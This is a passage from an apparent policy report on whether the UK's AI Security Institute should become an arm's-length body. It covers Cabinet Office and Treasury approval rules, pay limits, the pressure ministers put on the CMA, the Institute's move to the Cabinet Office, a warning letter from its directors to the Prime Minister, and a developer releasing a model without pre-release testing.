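The government wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. In October 2024 the then Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, had told investors that he would make regulators, including the CMA, take growth seriously. When he announced the change, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said he wanted regulators to make decisions that helped business. The next day the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, suggested that Bokkerink had made way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction.

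Critics replied that ministers had put pressure on a regulator meant to be independent. They also objected to choosing a former Amazon executive, because the CMA had gained its new powers over large technology companies only three weeks earlier. Some disputed the economic argument, saying that strong competition helps growth by giving new companies a chance against established ones.

Schedule 4 allows a chair to resign by writing to the Secretary of State. Because Bokkerink stepped down, ministers never had to show that he had failed in his duties. Limits on dismissal give a chair good grounds to refuse to leave, but do little to help a chair who decides the job is impossible without ministers' support.

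In May 2025 the government published a new "strategic steer", a statement of what it wants from the CMA. It asked the CMA to support growth and investment, to act quickly and predictably, and to avoid duplicating the work of regulators abroad. Earlier governments also issued steers. Steers are not binding, and the 2013 Act still requires the CMA to seek to promote competition for the benefit of consumers.

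In February 2025 the CMA promised to finish straightforward first-stage merger reviews in 25 working days, down from a target of 35. It is hard to say how much of this change was due to ministers' intervention, because the CMA's chief executive had already begun to review its approach to mergers in 2024. In October 2025 the CMA designated Apple and Google as subject to its new digital powers, against both companies' wishes. Ministers seem to have influenced the CMA's priorities and speed more than its decisions in individual cases.

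A similar change at an AI testing body could be harder for outsiders to judge. Merger decisions are public, and companies can challenge them in court, but if a new chair told testers to spend less time on a particular danger, outsiders might notice only that no report on it was published. Parliament could require the Secretary of State to publish the reasons whenever a chair leaves early, and require a select committee to question any replacement, including an interim one.

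### When a new one is justified

Official guidance discourages new non-ministerial departments. The Treasury accepts that the form can suit an organisation with professional duties if ministers' involvement would be inappropriate or damage its integrity. But it says the need for independence "is rarely enough" to justify one. It objects that no minister is directly in charge, which weakens accountability to Parliament. The Treasury prefers an NDPB where one could be made robustly independent.

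The Treasury also says the form is appropriate for "organisations of some size". It sets no minimum, and some non-ministerial departments have only a few hundred staff, including Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, and the Government Actuary's Department.

The Institute for Government's *The Strange Case of Non-Ministerial Departments* (2013) was harsher, calling them "an oxymoronic anomaly". Some departments insisted on their independence, while others were also executive agencies and so formally part of another department. The think tank recommended that the government create no more of them and eventually move regulators and watchdogs into a new category of "public interest body".

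The government reviewed its classifications soon afterwards. The Cabinet Office's *Report on the Outcome of the Classification Review* agreed that it was often unclear why a body had this status instead of being an agency or an NDPB. Academics who studied the category for the review thought the variety mattered less than the lack of clear rules about who answered to whom. The Cabinet Office kept the category because some functions need more freedom from ministers than the other forms provide, but said that new non-ministerial departments should be exceptional. It also ended the practice of giving new bodies both statuses.

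Under the current guidance, a small testing body would probably not qualify as a non-ministerial department. The Institute could argue that ministers should not influence test results, particularly when ministers are trying to attract investment from the companies being tested. But Parliament could also protect test results by law in a non-departmental public body, as it did for the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasts. The Institute also advises the Prime Minister and works closely with the security services, so it may benefit from staying close to ministers.

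A larger AI regulator would have a better case for being a non-ministerial department, especially if it could stop companies from releasing models. Its decisions would be worth billions of pounds to a few companies, and ministers would face heavy lobbying if they made those decisions themselves. The government could still choose an NDPB. Ofcom makes decisions of similar importance to large companies without being a government department.

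### Running a small department

Any new arm's-length body has many administrative duties. According to the Cabinet Office's *Setting Up a New Arm’s-Length Body (ALB)* (2024), it has to publish an annual report and accounts, respond to freedom of information requests, handle complaints and meet government standards on fraud. Whatever its size, it should also have a detailed operating plan.

The Children's Commissioner's office gives an idea of the burden on a very small organisation. It had 30 full-time equivalent staff and a budget of just over £3 million when Micon Metcalfe, who worked in finance and operations there, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee. The equivalent of 2.6 of them, nearly 9%, worked in finance and operations. Metcalfe said the problem was the amount of information and testing required, not preparing accounts in itself.

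A non-ministerial department also prepares its own Estimate, negotiates with the Treasury and publishes its own accounts. If these tasks, together with personnel, legal and parliamentary work, needed 25 people (an illustrative figure) regardless of the organisation's size, they would make up 2.5% of an organisation with 1,000 staff, roughly the size of the CMA, but 12.5% of one with 200.

A small department could reduce this cost by buying payroll, IT and personnel services from a larger one. The Treasury encourages such arrangements, normally at cost price. But the small department's accounting officer would still be responsible for its spending, and it would still need people who understood its budget.

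A separate Estimate also makes budgeting mistakes more serious. If a department spends more than Parliament has approved, it has to explain the excess and ask MPs to authorise it afterwards. A large department can often cover an unexpected bill with savings elsewhere, but a testing body with a £100 million budget might struggle to find an extra £5 million for computing late in the year. It might have to delay tests to stay within its limit.

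## How a new body is classified, approved and controlled

A minister can turn the AI Security Institute into an executive agency, a non-departmental public body (NDPB) or a non-ministerial department only if the Cabinet Office and the Treasury agree. Their policy is to refuse if there is any workable alternative. The new body would have to follow central rules on spending and pay, whichever form it took.

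### The 2010 review and its three tests

David Cameron's coalition government took office in May 2010 promising to cut the number of public bodies. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, led a review of about 900 of them. Departments first considered whether the state needed to do each body's work at all. If it did, the work could stay at arm's length from ministers only if it met at least one of three tests:

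- it was technical and needed outside expertise;
- it needed political impartiality;
- it involved establishing facts independently of ministers.

The Public Bodies Act 2011 let ministers abolish or merge many bodies by order, without a separate Act for each. According to Foster's *Tidying of the quangos* (2016), by 2015 the government had scrapped more than 190 bodies and merged over 160 others into fewer than 70.

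The Commons Public Administration Select Committee complained in January 2011 that the government had not defined the tests clearly. The technical test is particularly loose. Building a motorway needs engineers, for example, but a department can hire them.

The Cabinet Office still applies the tests to new bodies, in slightly stronger words. The work must need "absolute" political impartiality, and the public must be able to see that it is impartial.

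### The 2016 review and its three classes

The 2010 tests help ministers decide whether work should be done at arm's length, but not which kind of body should do it. In November 2014 the government began reviewing the classes of public body. It received 55 written responses and held workshops with officials and public bodies.

In 2016 the Cabinet Office published the review's report, which called the classification system "not fit for purpose". Many of the people consulted could not tell the classes apart. Some bodies fitted more than one class and others fitted none. Officials spent a lot of time investigating forms of body that turned out to be unsuitable.

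The review cut the classes to three: executive agencies, NDPBs and non-ministerial departments. It also decided that a body's class should depend on how much freedom from ministers it needs to do its work. The reviewers considered two other principles:

- The Institute for Government wanted classes based on what bodies do, so that all regulators, for instance, might belong to one class. The reviewers thought this would be disruptive and would not suit the many bodies with several functions.
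- A Commons committee wanted classes that showed each body's legal status. The reviewers agreed that this was relevant, but thought a body's need for freedom mattered more.

A weakness of this principle is that ministers decide how much freedom a body needs, even though giving it more freedom would reduce their own control. A minister who wants to influence which AI models the Institute tests has a reason to conclude that it needs little freedom.

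The reviewers also found too much bureaucracy around small advisory bodies. More than three quarters of advisory NDPBs spent less than £50,000 a year, and a routine review of one cost more than its annual budget. The reviewers recommended turning some of these bodies into expert committees, which departments run themselves. A minister who only wanted outside experts to comment on the Institute's work could therefore appoint an expert committee without creating an arm's-length body.

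### The approval procedure

The current procedure dates from March 2018. Cabinet Office minister Turley confirmed in March 2026 that it had not changed since July 2024, although the government now considers some additional principles (*Arms Length Bodies*, 2026).

**Alternatives to a new body.** The Cabinet Office says officials in the department must first consider other ways of doing the work. A company, charity or local council might do it, or the department could do it itself. Officials must also consider existing public bodies, a temporary body lasting less than three years, and an informal group or committee.

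This could be the hardest step for the Institute, because it already tests models inside a department. Officials would have to explain what a separate body could do that a directorate could not, and why an existing organisation, such as Ofcom or the National Physical Laboratory, could not take over the work.

The proposal must pass at least one of the three tests from 2010. Passing does not guarantee approval, because a better alternative may exist.

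**Statistical classification.** The department completes a questionnaire for the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and sends it to the Treasury's classification team, which predicts how the ONS will classify the body. The department does not have to wait for the ONS's decision. If the body is likely to be in central government, the rest of the procedure applies. A body that would get most of its income from sales could be a public corporation instead.

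**Cabinet Office classification.** Officials propose one of the three classes, and specialists in their department check the proposal. The specialists label the proposal red if the new body is likely to be an arm's-length body, green if it is not, and amber if they are unsure. A red label does not mean the proposal has failed. The Cabinet Office then confirms the class.

In its business case, the department must compare the costs and benefits of several options, including leaving things as they are. It must also show how much more a new body would cost than using the department or an existing body.

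**Approval by ministers.** The responsible minister writes to the Minister for the Cabinet Office and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, who must both approve the proposal before the government announces it. This applies even to a "shadow" body, an early version that prepares for the real one. The government may also need a Cabinet committee's agreement. The department then publishes the business case, without confidential material, and agrees a framework document with the new body.

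The July 2026 reorganisation put the Institute at the centre of government. If a Cabinet Office minister now proposed making it an arm's-length body, the Cabinet Office would assess its own proposal, and the Treasury would be the main independent check.

Location could be another obstacle, because new bodies must normally be at least 60 miles from central London. A department that wants an exemption must show an "unequivocal business need". The Institute is based in London, where it can recruit from AI companies and universities, but its staff might have to move if the Cabinet Office did not accept this as a sufficient need.

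#### What changed in 2025

In April 2025 the government began reviewing every arm's-length body. It also applies the review's four principles to proposals for new ones, as then Cabinet Office minister Gould (2025), in *Non-departmental Public Bodies*, explained. They are:

- ministers should oversee important policy decisions;
- bodies should not duplicate each other's work;
- the government should not need a separate body just to deal with outside groups;
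- independent advice should remain available where it is needed.

These principles make it harder to justify a body that would make AI policy than one that would only test models and report the results.

### Testing, advice and enforcement

The Institute tests models and advises ministers, and some people want it or another body to enforce rules on AI companies. The case for an arm's-length body is stronger for some of these tasks than for others.

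| Task | Technical work needing outside expertise | Political impartiality | Facts established independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Probably | Yes, for the results | Yes |
| Advising ministers on policy | Sometimes | Not usually | Not usually |
| Enforcing rules on companies | Partly | Yes, in individual cases | Yes, when investigating |

**Testing** has its strongest case under the facts test, because the public would have more reason to trust a result that a minister keen to attract AI investment could not alter or suppress. Its case under the technical test is weaker. The work needs rare skills, but the Institute has recruited its experts while remaining part of a department.

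The right type of body to give **advice** depends on who the advice is for. If the Prime Minister wants confidential advice on how to respond to a dangerous model, officials who work closely with him can provide it, and they should know what else he is considering. Published assessments of AI risks are more like testing, because readers need to trust that ministers have not changed them. An expert committee might still be enough to secure that trust.

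**Enforcement** combines political decisions with decisions that ministers should not make. Parliament or ministers should decide how much risk from AI the country will accept, because this means weighing safety against economic growth and other goals. Treasury rules also prevent an arm's-length body from taking decisions that ministers should take. But once the rules exist, a minister should not decide whether to fine a particular company, especially one about to announce a large investment, so this part of enforcement easily passes the impartiality test.

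A proposal needs to pass only one of the Cabinet Office's tests, so a body responsible for testing, policy advice and enforcement could qualify on its testing work alone. Ministers could still keep policy advice in a department and move only testing and enforcement to the new body. However, testers and advisers work closely together, and separating them would mean hiring more people with the same scarce skills.

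### Spending controls

Even with an independent board and its own Act, a new body would have to follow the rules in *Managing Public Money*, including the requirement to get Treasury consent for novel or contentious spending, unless the Treasury agreed an exemption.

The Cabinet Office has additional controls on particular kinds of spending, including advertising, consultancy, temporary workers, technology, property and redundancy payments. In November 2024, for example, it announced that a secretary of state would have to approve consultancy contracts worth more than £600,000 or lasting more than nine months.

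These controls could slow down an AI testing body, which might need to buy a lot of computing power within weeks or hire contractors to examine a model shortly before its release. A department can negotiate exemptions when it sets up a body, and an exemption for computing power would be an obvious one to request.

### Why a new employer cannot simply pay more

NDPBs are separate employers, but the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) covers them as well as departments, executive agencies and non-ministerial departments. It limits the increase in each organisation's pay costs to 3.5% for the year, excluding employers' pension and National Insurance contributions. Individual staff can get larger or smaller rises.

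Suppose a testing body employs 200 people with an average salary of £70,000, so its pay bill is £14 million. The limit allows it to spend another £490,000 on pay. Raising the salaries of 40 specialists by £50,000 each would cost £2 million, or about 14% of the pay bill, and would leave nothing for the other 160 staff.

The body could apply for more, but the rules are strict:

- For a larger increase, it needs approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury. It must show that recruitment problems seriously threaten its work, and savings must cover the extra cost in the medium term.
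- Officials can approve smaller requests that affect fewer than 500 staff and add less than 1% to the normal limit for that group. In the example, this would allow less than £140,000 more.
- Extra allowances for scarce digital, data and cyber staff do not count towards the 3.5%, but employers usually have to pay for them by using fewer contractors.

The deadline for exceptional requests for 2026–27 was 31 October 2026. Organisations that already have approved pay arrangements outside the guidance are exempt from it.

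The limit applies to increases, so a body's starting salaries matter a great deal, but the department and the Treasury will normally have agreed those too. The Cabinet Office notes that most founding Acts require the sponsor department's minister to approve staff terms and conditions.

The government centrally sets the pay framework for senior civil servants in directorates, executive agencies and non-ministerial departments each year, on the advice of an independent pay review body, according to *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026). An NDPB's senior staff are usually outside that framework, but their department or the Treasury may still have to approve their pay. The Treasury's 2018 guidance set the threshold for Treasury approval at a salary of £150,000 or performance pay above £17,500. Leading AI companies can pay experienced researchers several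 times that salary, often partly in shares.

The Chancellor granted the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) its exemption, and the Treasury has also agreed exceptions for some of the Institute's staff. An independent body might be better placed to ask for either, but ministers could refuse.

Even with permission to double its researchers' salaries, a testing body would have to employ fewer people or buy less computing power unless its sponsor department increased its grant.

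### Moving an existing team

Turning the Institute into an executive agency would be fairly simple for its staff, because their department would still employ them. A new NDPB would normally become their employer, which would raise questions about their contracts and pensions.

The Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations (TUPE) normally protect staff pay and conditions when work moves to a new employer. They do not cover every reorganisation within government, but Cabinet Office policy is to give staff similar protection where TUPE does not apply. An Act can also let a minister make a "transfer scheme", a legal document that moves particular staff, property and contracts to a new body.

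The new NDPB would therefore start with many people on civil service terms. If it offered recruits higher salaries, existing testers might earn less than new colleagues doing the same job. Raising everyone's pay to match could exceed the limit on pay costs.

During the change, civil servants could work for the new body on secondment and keep their existing employer. The Cabinet Office considers secondment suitable for short periods. It could suit someone who wanted to try the new body before leaving the civil service.

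**Pensions.** TUPE does not preserve most rights in workplace pension schemes. To keep staff in the civil service scheme, the government usually adds the new body to a list in the Superannuation Act 1972, often through the body's founding Act. Otherwise the body needs a different scheme.

The civil service pension scheme could help retain existing staff, but it costs employers far more than a scheme like ARIA's. A researcher who expects to stay for three years might prefer a higher salary to a generous pension. But the limit on pay costs excludes employers' pension contributions, so a body that moved money from pensions to salaries could exceed the limit without spending more overall.

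**Contracts and information.** A transfer scheme could move the department's contracts for the Institute's computing power to the new body. Agreements with AI developers might need more care, because a company that agreed to show the department an unreleased model might want to renegotiate before another organisation saw it. The new body would need secure buildings and computers before it could handle secret information.

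#### Spending before the Act passes

Ministers usually need an Act to create an NDPB, and they may have to wait for time in Parliament. The committee that plans the government's legislation usually receives about twice as many requests for bills as it can fit into a session, according to the Cabinet Office.

Under the Treasury's "new services rule", a department normally needs specific legal authority, as well as money from an Estimate, for continuing spending on a new public service. Before the bill giving that authority becomes law, officials can develop the policy and study how the body would work. They should not normally rent its offices, recruit its staff or buy major computer systems, even if they expect the bill to pass.

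If the work is urgent, the Treasury may let a department spend earlier, using an advance from a reserve called the Contingencies Fund. The Treasury normally expects the bill to have passed second reading in the Commons, when MPs vote on its general principles. The department must repay the advance once Parliament has approved the money.

The Institute already exists, so its department could keep paying for model testing while Parliament debated a bill. The department would find it harder to justify extra costs, such as a chief executive for the new body or a team to use powers Parliament had not yet granted.

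The new body will need leaders before it opens. The Cabinet Office recommends appointing the chair first, because the chair should help choose the rest of the board. The new body cannot employ anyone before it exists, so the department may temporarily put the chief executive and other senior managers on its own payroll. The body usually needs a finance director before the department will give it any money.

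The department must review the body after it has operated for 18 to 24 months, and may then close it and take the work back.

#### How long it takes and what it costs

The government moved quickly to set up Great British Energy, a public company that invests in clean energy. It introduced the bill in July 2024, three weeks after winning a general election, and named the company's chair the same day. The bill became law in May 2025. The October 2024 Budget provided £25 million to set up the company and £100 million for energy projects in 2025–26. The Institute for Government's *Tracker* of new public bodies records this £125 million as initial funding.

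An AI testing body should cost less to set up if it took over the Institute's staff and equipment. But other bodies have taken longer to set up than Great British Energy, which was one of the government's most prominent election promises. A review of football recommended an independent regulator in November 2021. The Conservative government introduced a bill in March 2024, but the bill fell when the government called an election two months later. Labour introduced its own version in October 2024, and the Football Governance Act became law in July 2025. The government did not announce the non-executive members of the regulator's board until that November.

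Work to set up a public body can continue long after the law creating it passes. The government expected the Local Audit Office, which will coordinate audits of English councils, to be legally established by autumn 2026 but not fully working until 2027–28, according to the Institute for Government. If the AI Security Institute became an NDPB on a similar timetable, its managers could spend two or three years on the change while AI models continued to improve.

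### Pressure against new bodies since 2025

In April 2025, the government launched a review of arm's-length bodies and told departments to justify every one. According to the Cabinet Office, the government would close any body that could not be justified, merge it or return its work to a department. Local Government Lawyer's *Government to review every quango “to see if its existence is justified”* reported that the government expected bodies with large policy roles to be the most likely to return to departments.

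According to Anderson (2026), in *Arms Length Bodies*, the review was still under way in January 2026. The government was already abolishing NHS England and had decided to close two smaller bodies, Building Digital UK (broadband) and LocatED (school sites). Some closures lead to a new body. Turley (2025), in *Public Sector*, told MPs that the government had announced in July 2025 that it would abolish the water regulator Ofwat and replace it with a more powerful one.

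Andy Burnham's government has continued the policy. In July 2026 the Cabinet agreed to move powers from central government to mayors and councils, and considered what this would mean for arm's-length bodies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Rewiring the State* (2026). In November Louise Haigh, First Secretary of State and in effect Burnham's deputy, told business leaders that earlier governments had been wrong to hand accountability to "unelected regulators and arm's-length bodies" (Haigh, *CBI Keynote Speech*, 2026).

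Haigh said the government would ask which of these bodies' functions it could devolve, dissolve or give to departments. According to McKeon and Montague's *Nature quango facing extinction* (2026), the government was reviewing the Environment Agency and might abolish Natural England, its adviser on nature. The Institute for Government's *Natural England, quango culls and the choices that ministers must consider* warned ministers to be "utterly sure of their intentions" before abolishing such bodies.

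The government has created new bodies throughout this period, but people disagree about how many:

| Source | Date | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the House of Lords | May 2025 | 26 planned or being set up |
| The government | February 2026 | 10 announced since July 2024 |
| The Institute for Government | March 2026 | 21 listed, of which 9 had launched |
| City AM | November 2026 | At least 15 set up since 2024 |

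The Lords figure comes from an exchange published by Westminster Brief, and the government's figure comes from another answer, *Arms Length Bodies* (Turley, 2026). The City AM figure comes from *The blob* (Evans, 2026), an opinion article introducing a series on public bodies by the think tank Policy Exchange.

The Institute for Government's count casts some doubt on the City AM figure. It lists nine launched bodies, including the National Wealth Fund (an expanded version of the UK Infrastructure Bank) and the National Energy System Operator, which is a public corporation and so not an arm's-length body. It lists the Ethics and Integrity Commission as only announced, but the commission replaced an older committee in July 2025, and counting it gives ten. Evans could still be right if five more opened between March and November 2026, which is possible because several were waiting for Parliament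 to pass their bills. Under either count, ministers can get a new body approved if they want it enough.

Ministers have also kept some new organisations inside departments. The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority is a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office that absorbed an existing executive agency. The Regulatory Innovation Office, which tries to speed up approval of new technologies, began as part of the science department. In the same tracker, the Institute for Government said AI regulation could go either to a unit like these or to a separate body.

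Haigh's preference for ministerial control supports keeping the Institute as a unit within its department. Ministers would then need an Act to take a model-access power themselves, but they would not need a transfer scheme, a new pension arrangement or approval for a new body.

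## How the Institute has worked as part of a department, 2023 to 2026

The AI Security Institute has always been part of a ministerial department, first the science department and now the Cabinet Office. It has still hired specialists from outside the civil service, paid many of them well above ordinary government rates and advised the Prime Minister directly. But in September 2026 Anthropic released a model without letting the Institute test it first, and no minister had the power to require the test.

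### From taskforce to Institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June and reported directly to the Prime Minister and the science secretary. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park.

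Peter Kyle changed the Institute's priorities when he renamed it in February 2025. His department said the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a joint team with the Home Office to research how criminals could misuse AI.

Kyle had promised in 2024 to make the Institute an arm's-length body, but it remained a directorate. Meanwhile, the science department was absorbing existing arm's-length bodies. According to the department's annual report for 2025–26 (DSIT, 2026), Building Digital UK changed from an executive agency to a directorate in November 2025, and the UK Space Agency followed in April 2026.

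By the time of that report, the Institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and made access agreements with the major developers. Other countries' institutes and independent testers were using Inspect, the Institute's free software for running evaluations.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

The department published its annual report on 14 July 2026. On 20 July Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, announced that he was abolishing the department.

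The government said in its fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, that responsibility for the Institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector would move to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser, would lead the government's overall AI strategy from the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This taskforce is separate from the one that became the Institute in 2023.

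Ball (2026) differs slightly in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, writing that the new No. 10 unit is in charge of the Institute. When the Institute posted a letter to the Prime Minister on 30 November, its website still described it as part of the abolished department.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, speaks for the Institute in practice, though the government did not name a minister for it in the fact sheet. Burnham promoted him to attend Cabinet, though not as a full member. Ball thought it unclear how much AI policy Narayan would oversee day to day, because Burnham had also given parts of it to the culture and business departments.

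None of these steps needed an Act, and ministers could also widen the Institute's remit without one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for example, want the Institute to support British companies that check AI systems for customers, which they say would take "a conscious political decision".

A move like this can still disrupt work. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball in July that he did not expect to get anything done before September or October, while officials found out who they worked for. He was talking about digital policy in general, so his comment does not show that the Institute's testing slowed down.

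### How the Institute hires

The figure of more than 100 technical staff excludes people working in policy, operations and recruitment, so the Institute's total headcount is higher.

The ordinary civil service recruitment rules suited these jobs poorly. In 2024 the Institute told the Civil Service Commission that the researchers it wanted could normally go from application to starting work within a week. The department argued that the Institute had to be set up quickly and that the skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government.

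The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a pilot of "Class Approvals". Under it, the Institute could appoint a small number of people without open competition, as long as the roles and the selection process met agreed conditions. Candidates had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews.

The Institute reported regularly on how it used these approvals, and the Commission then expanded the pilot. The Commission also raised the number of exceptions the whole department could make. Other organisations now use the same approach.

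It is hard to tell how many of the Institute's staff came in this way. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 and above (directors and more senior officials). Most people who test models hold less senior posts, so they would not appear on that list.

Appointments made through an exception are also limited to a fixed period, even in AI, which the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives as an example of a field where the civil service "simply struggles to recruit". The science department held the allowance for exceptions, so the Institute presumably now depends on the Cabinet Office's allowance.

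The Institute has also worked around the civil service nationality rules for its technical staff. According to its careers page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the usual requirements. The foreign technical staff probably work under certificates issued under the Aliens' Employment Act 1955.

This weakens one of the main arguments for turning the Institute into a non-departmental public body (NDPB). The change would reduce paperwork and remove the risk that a later government would stop giving special permission, but it would not let the Institute hire a group of technical candidates it currently has to turn away.

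The Institute also has its own recruitment team, which looks for people who would not normally apply to the civil service. Adam Beaumont, then its director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the Institute's experts came from around the world and had direct experience of the most advanced AI.

### Pay and turnover

Job advertisements in 2025 offered the Institute's technical staff total pay of £65,000 to £145,000 a year, made up of a normal civil service salary and an allowance for technical skills. The lowest package combined a salary of £35,720 with an allowance of £29,280. The highest combined a salary of £68,770 with an allowance of £76,230, so the allowance was more than half of the total.

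The allowance let the department pay a few specialists much more without raising salaries for everyone in the same grade. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) needed an exemption from the Chancellor to pay its senior staff more, while the Institute, as a directorate, got much of the same benefit from the allowance. But the allowance depends on continued approval inside government, and a new minister could try to reduce it for future recruits.

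Managers at the Institute earn less than they could at ARIA. In June 2026 the Institute's *Director AISI* advertised a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 for a director. ARIA pays its chief executive more than twice the top of that range. A senior researcher on £145,000 would have earned more than a director who started on £100,000.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the Institute pays less than private companies but think it has been effective at bringing leading technical people into government. Some researchers may accept lower pay because they want to work on public safety or see models before release.

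People outside government cannot easily check whether these researchers stay. Unlike an executive agency or an NDPB, the Institute does not have to publish its own accounts, so there are no published turnover figures to compare with those of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory or ARIA. High turnover might not mean that the Institute struggles to keep staff, since many of its appointments may be temporary by design.

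### Money from three governments

The Institute inherited the taskforce's £100 million from Sunak's government. In the Institute's founding paper, that government said it would maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, as long as the Institute could show it still needed the money. Later governments were free to drop this policy commitment.

Labour kept funding the Institute under Keir Starmer and then Burnham. On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced "an additional £120 million investment" for testing, research and technical standards, as part of a package of AI spending for the Budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

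The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover. The total is more than the taskforce's initial funding, but spread over three years it would be £40 million a year. Without separate accounts, MPs will find it hard to check how much of the money reaches the Institute and whether the Cabinet Office cuts the Institute's other funding at the same time.

The announcement also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The Institute is a separate organisation and does not receive these credits. But the ministers who can decide what the Institute works on and publishes now want help from two of the companies whose models their officials test.

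### Directors and advisers

Oliver Ilott, a career civil servant, was the Institute's first director. Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, joined in 2025 and served as interim director. By November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were both directors. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI when Sunak was Prime Minister.

Other senior jobs were changing at about the same time. The Institute advertised for a chief research officer in June 2026. In September Jade Leung announced that she was leaving, because of personal circumstances, her full-time posts as the Institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

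Leung had helped to establish the Institute and build its technical team. While she held both jobs, her role as the Prime Minister's AI adviser gave the Institute exceptionally good access to him. It also meant that she was advising him on the technology's economic benefits while helping to run the tests that investigated its dangers.

On 23 September the government announced that Leung would become vice-chair of the Institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) adds that she would take up a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

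Leung can advise the Institute's directors and keep them in touch with the taskforce, but she does not sit on a board with legal control of the organisation, as the vice-chair of an NDPB would. Ministers could end her role without asking Parliament.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter about the pace of AI development. He read parts of it to the Liaison Committee the next day. No. 10 published it that afternoon, and the Institute put it on its website as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

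The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far the process would go. One possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

They also wrote that current techniques for making AI safe had significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

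Burnham told the committee that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributes these words to the Institute. In the transcript Byrne published, they are Burnham's own comment, made just after he read out a more cautiously worded passage from the directors.

The letter shows that officials inside government can give a prime minister alarming advice in plain language without an independent board. Their closeness to the Prime Minister probably helped. An independent body could have published the same warning, but he might not have read it out to a committee of senior MPs a day later.

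The letter is weaker evidence that the Institute could publish something ministers disliked, because publishing it helped Burnham, who used it to support his call for international guardrails. He had already said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He also told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking.

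A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed the government. If the directors had written that the £120 million was too little, or that a model several departments were about to adopt was unsafe, ministers could have kept the letter private. Someone might have obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act, although the government can withhold some policy advice.

Officials might also be less candid if they expect ministers to publish their letters. They could leave out tentative concerns, or the names of companies whose agreement is needed for future tests.

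### The release of Mythos 5.1

The Institute had tested Anthropic's earlier Mythos and Fable models before their release, but Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the Institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the Institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

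News came out on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit the model (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The access agreements the department had celebrated in July did not prevent this.

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked leading AI companies not to give the Institute new models until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The next day, Kelly (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic might both withhold new models. The problem had now spread to OpenAI, and it was the second time in a month for Anthropic.

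Access returned after 17 days. Narayan said on 12 October that the Institute would keep testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). It is not clear whether the White House's request also explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, because Politico reported the request about two weeks after that release became public.

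The companies and the government have since described the relationship as healthy. A Foreign Office minister told MPs on 3 December that the Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The next day, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland called the company's work with the Institute an "important collaboration" in a letter to a Commons committee.

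That letter also shows how much depends on what a company is willing to share. The committee had asked about a report on Anthropic's research by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic had removed some information from the published version because it was commercially sensitive. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, told the committee that the company could not provide it and accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify.

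Missing an early test matters even though the Institute can often use a model as customers do once it is public. If testers find a serious weakness before release, the developer has time to fix it before criminals can exploit it. Developers can also help testers find out what a model can do by giving them special access, such as a version with fewer safeguards.

### What a different form or new powers would have changed

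Without legal powers over companies, the Institute could not have insisted on testing Mythos 5.1, whichever type of public body it was. The White House might have seen a more independent body as less a part of a foreign government, but it would still have been a British public body asking for a favour.

A power to access models could have changed the outcome even if the Institute had remained a directorate. To be useful, it would have needed to apply before a model's release and give testers enough time to test.

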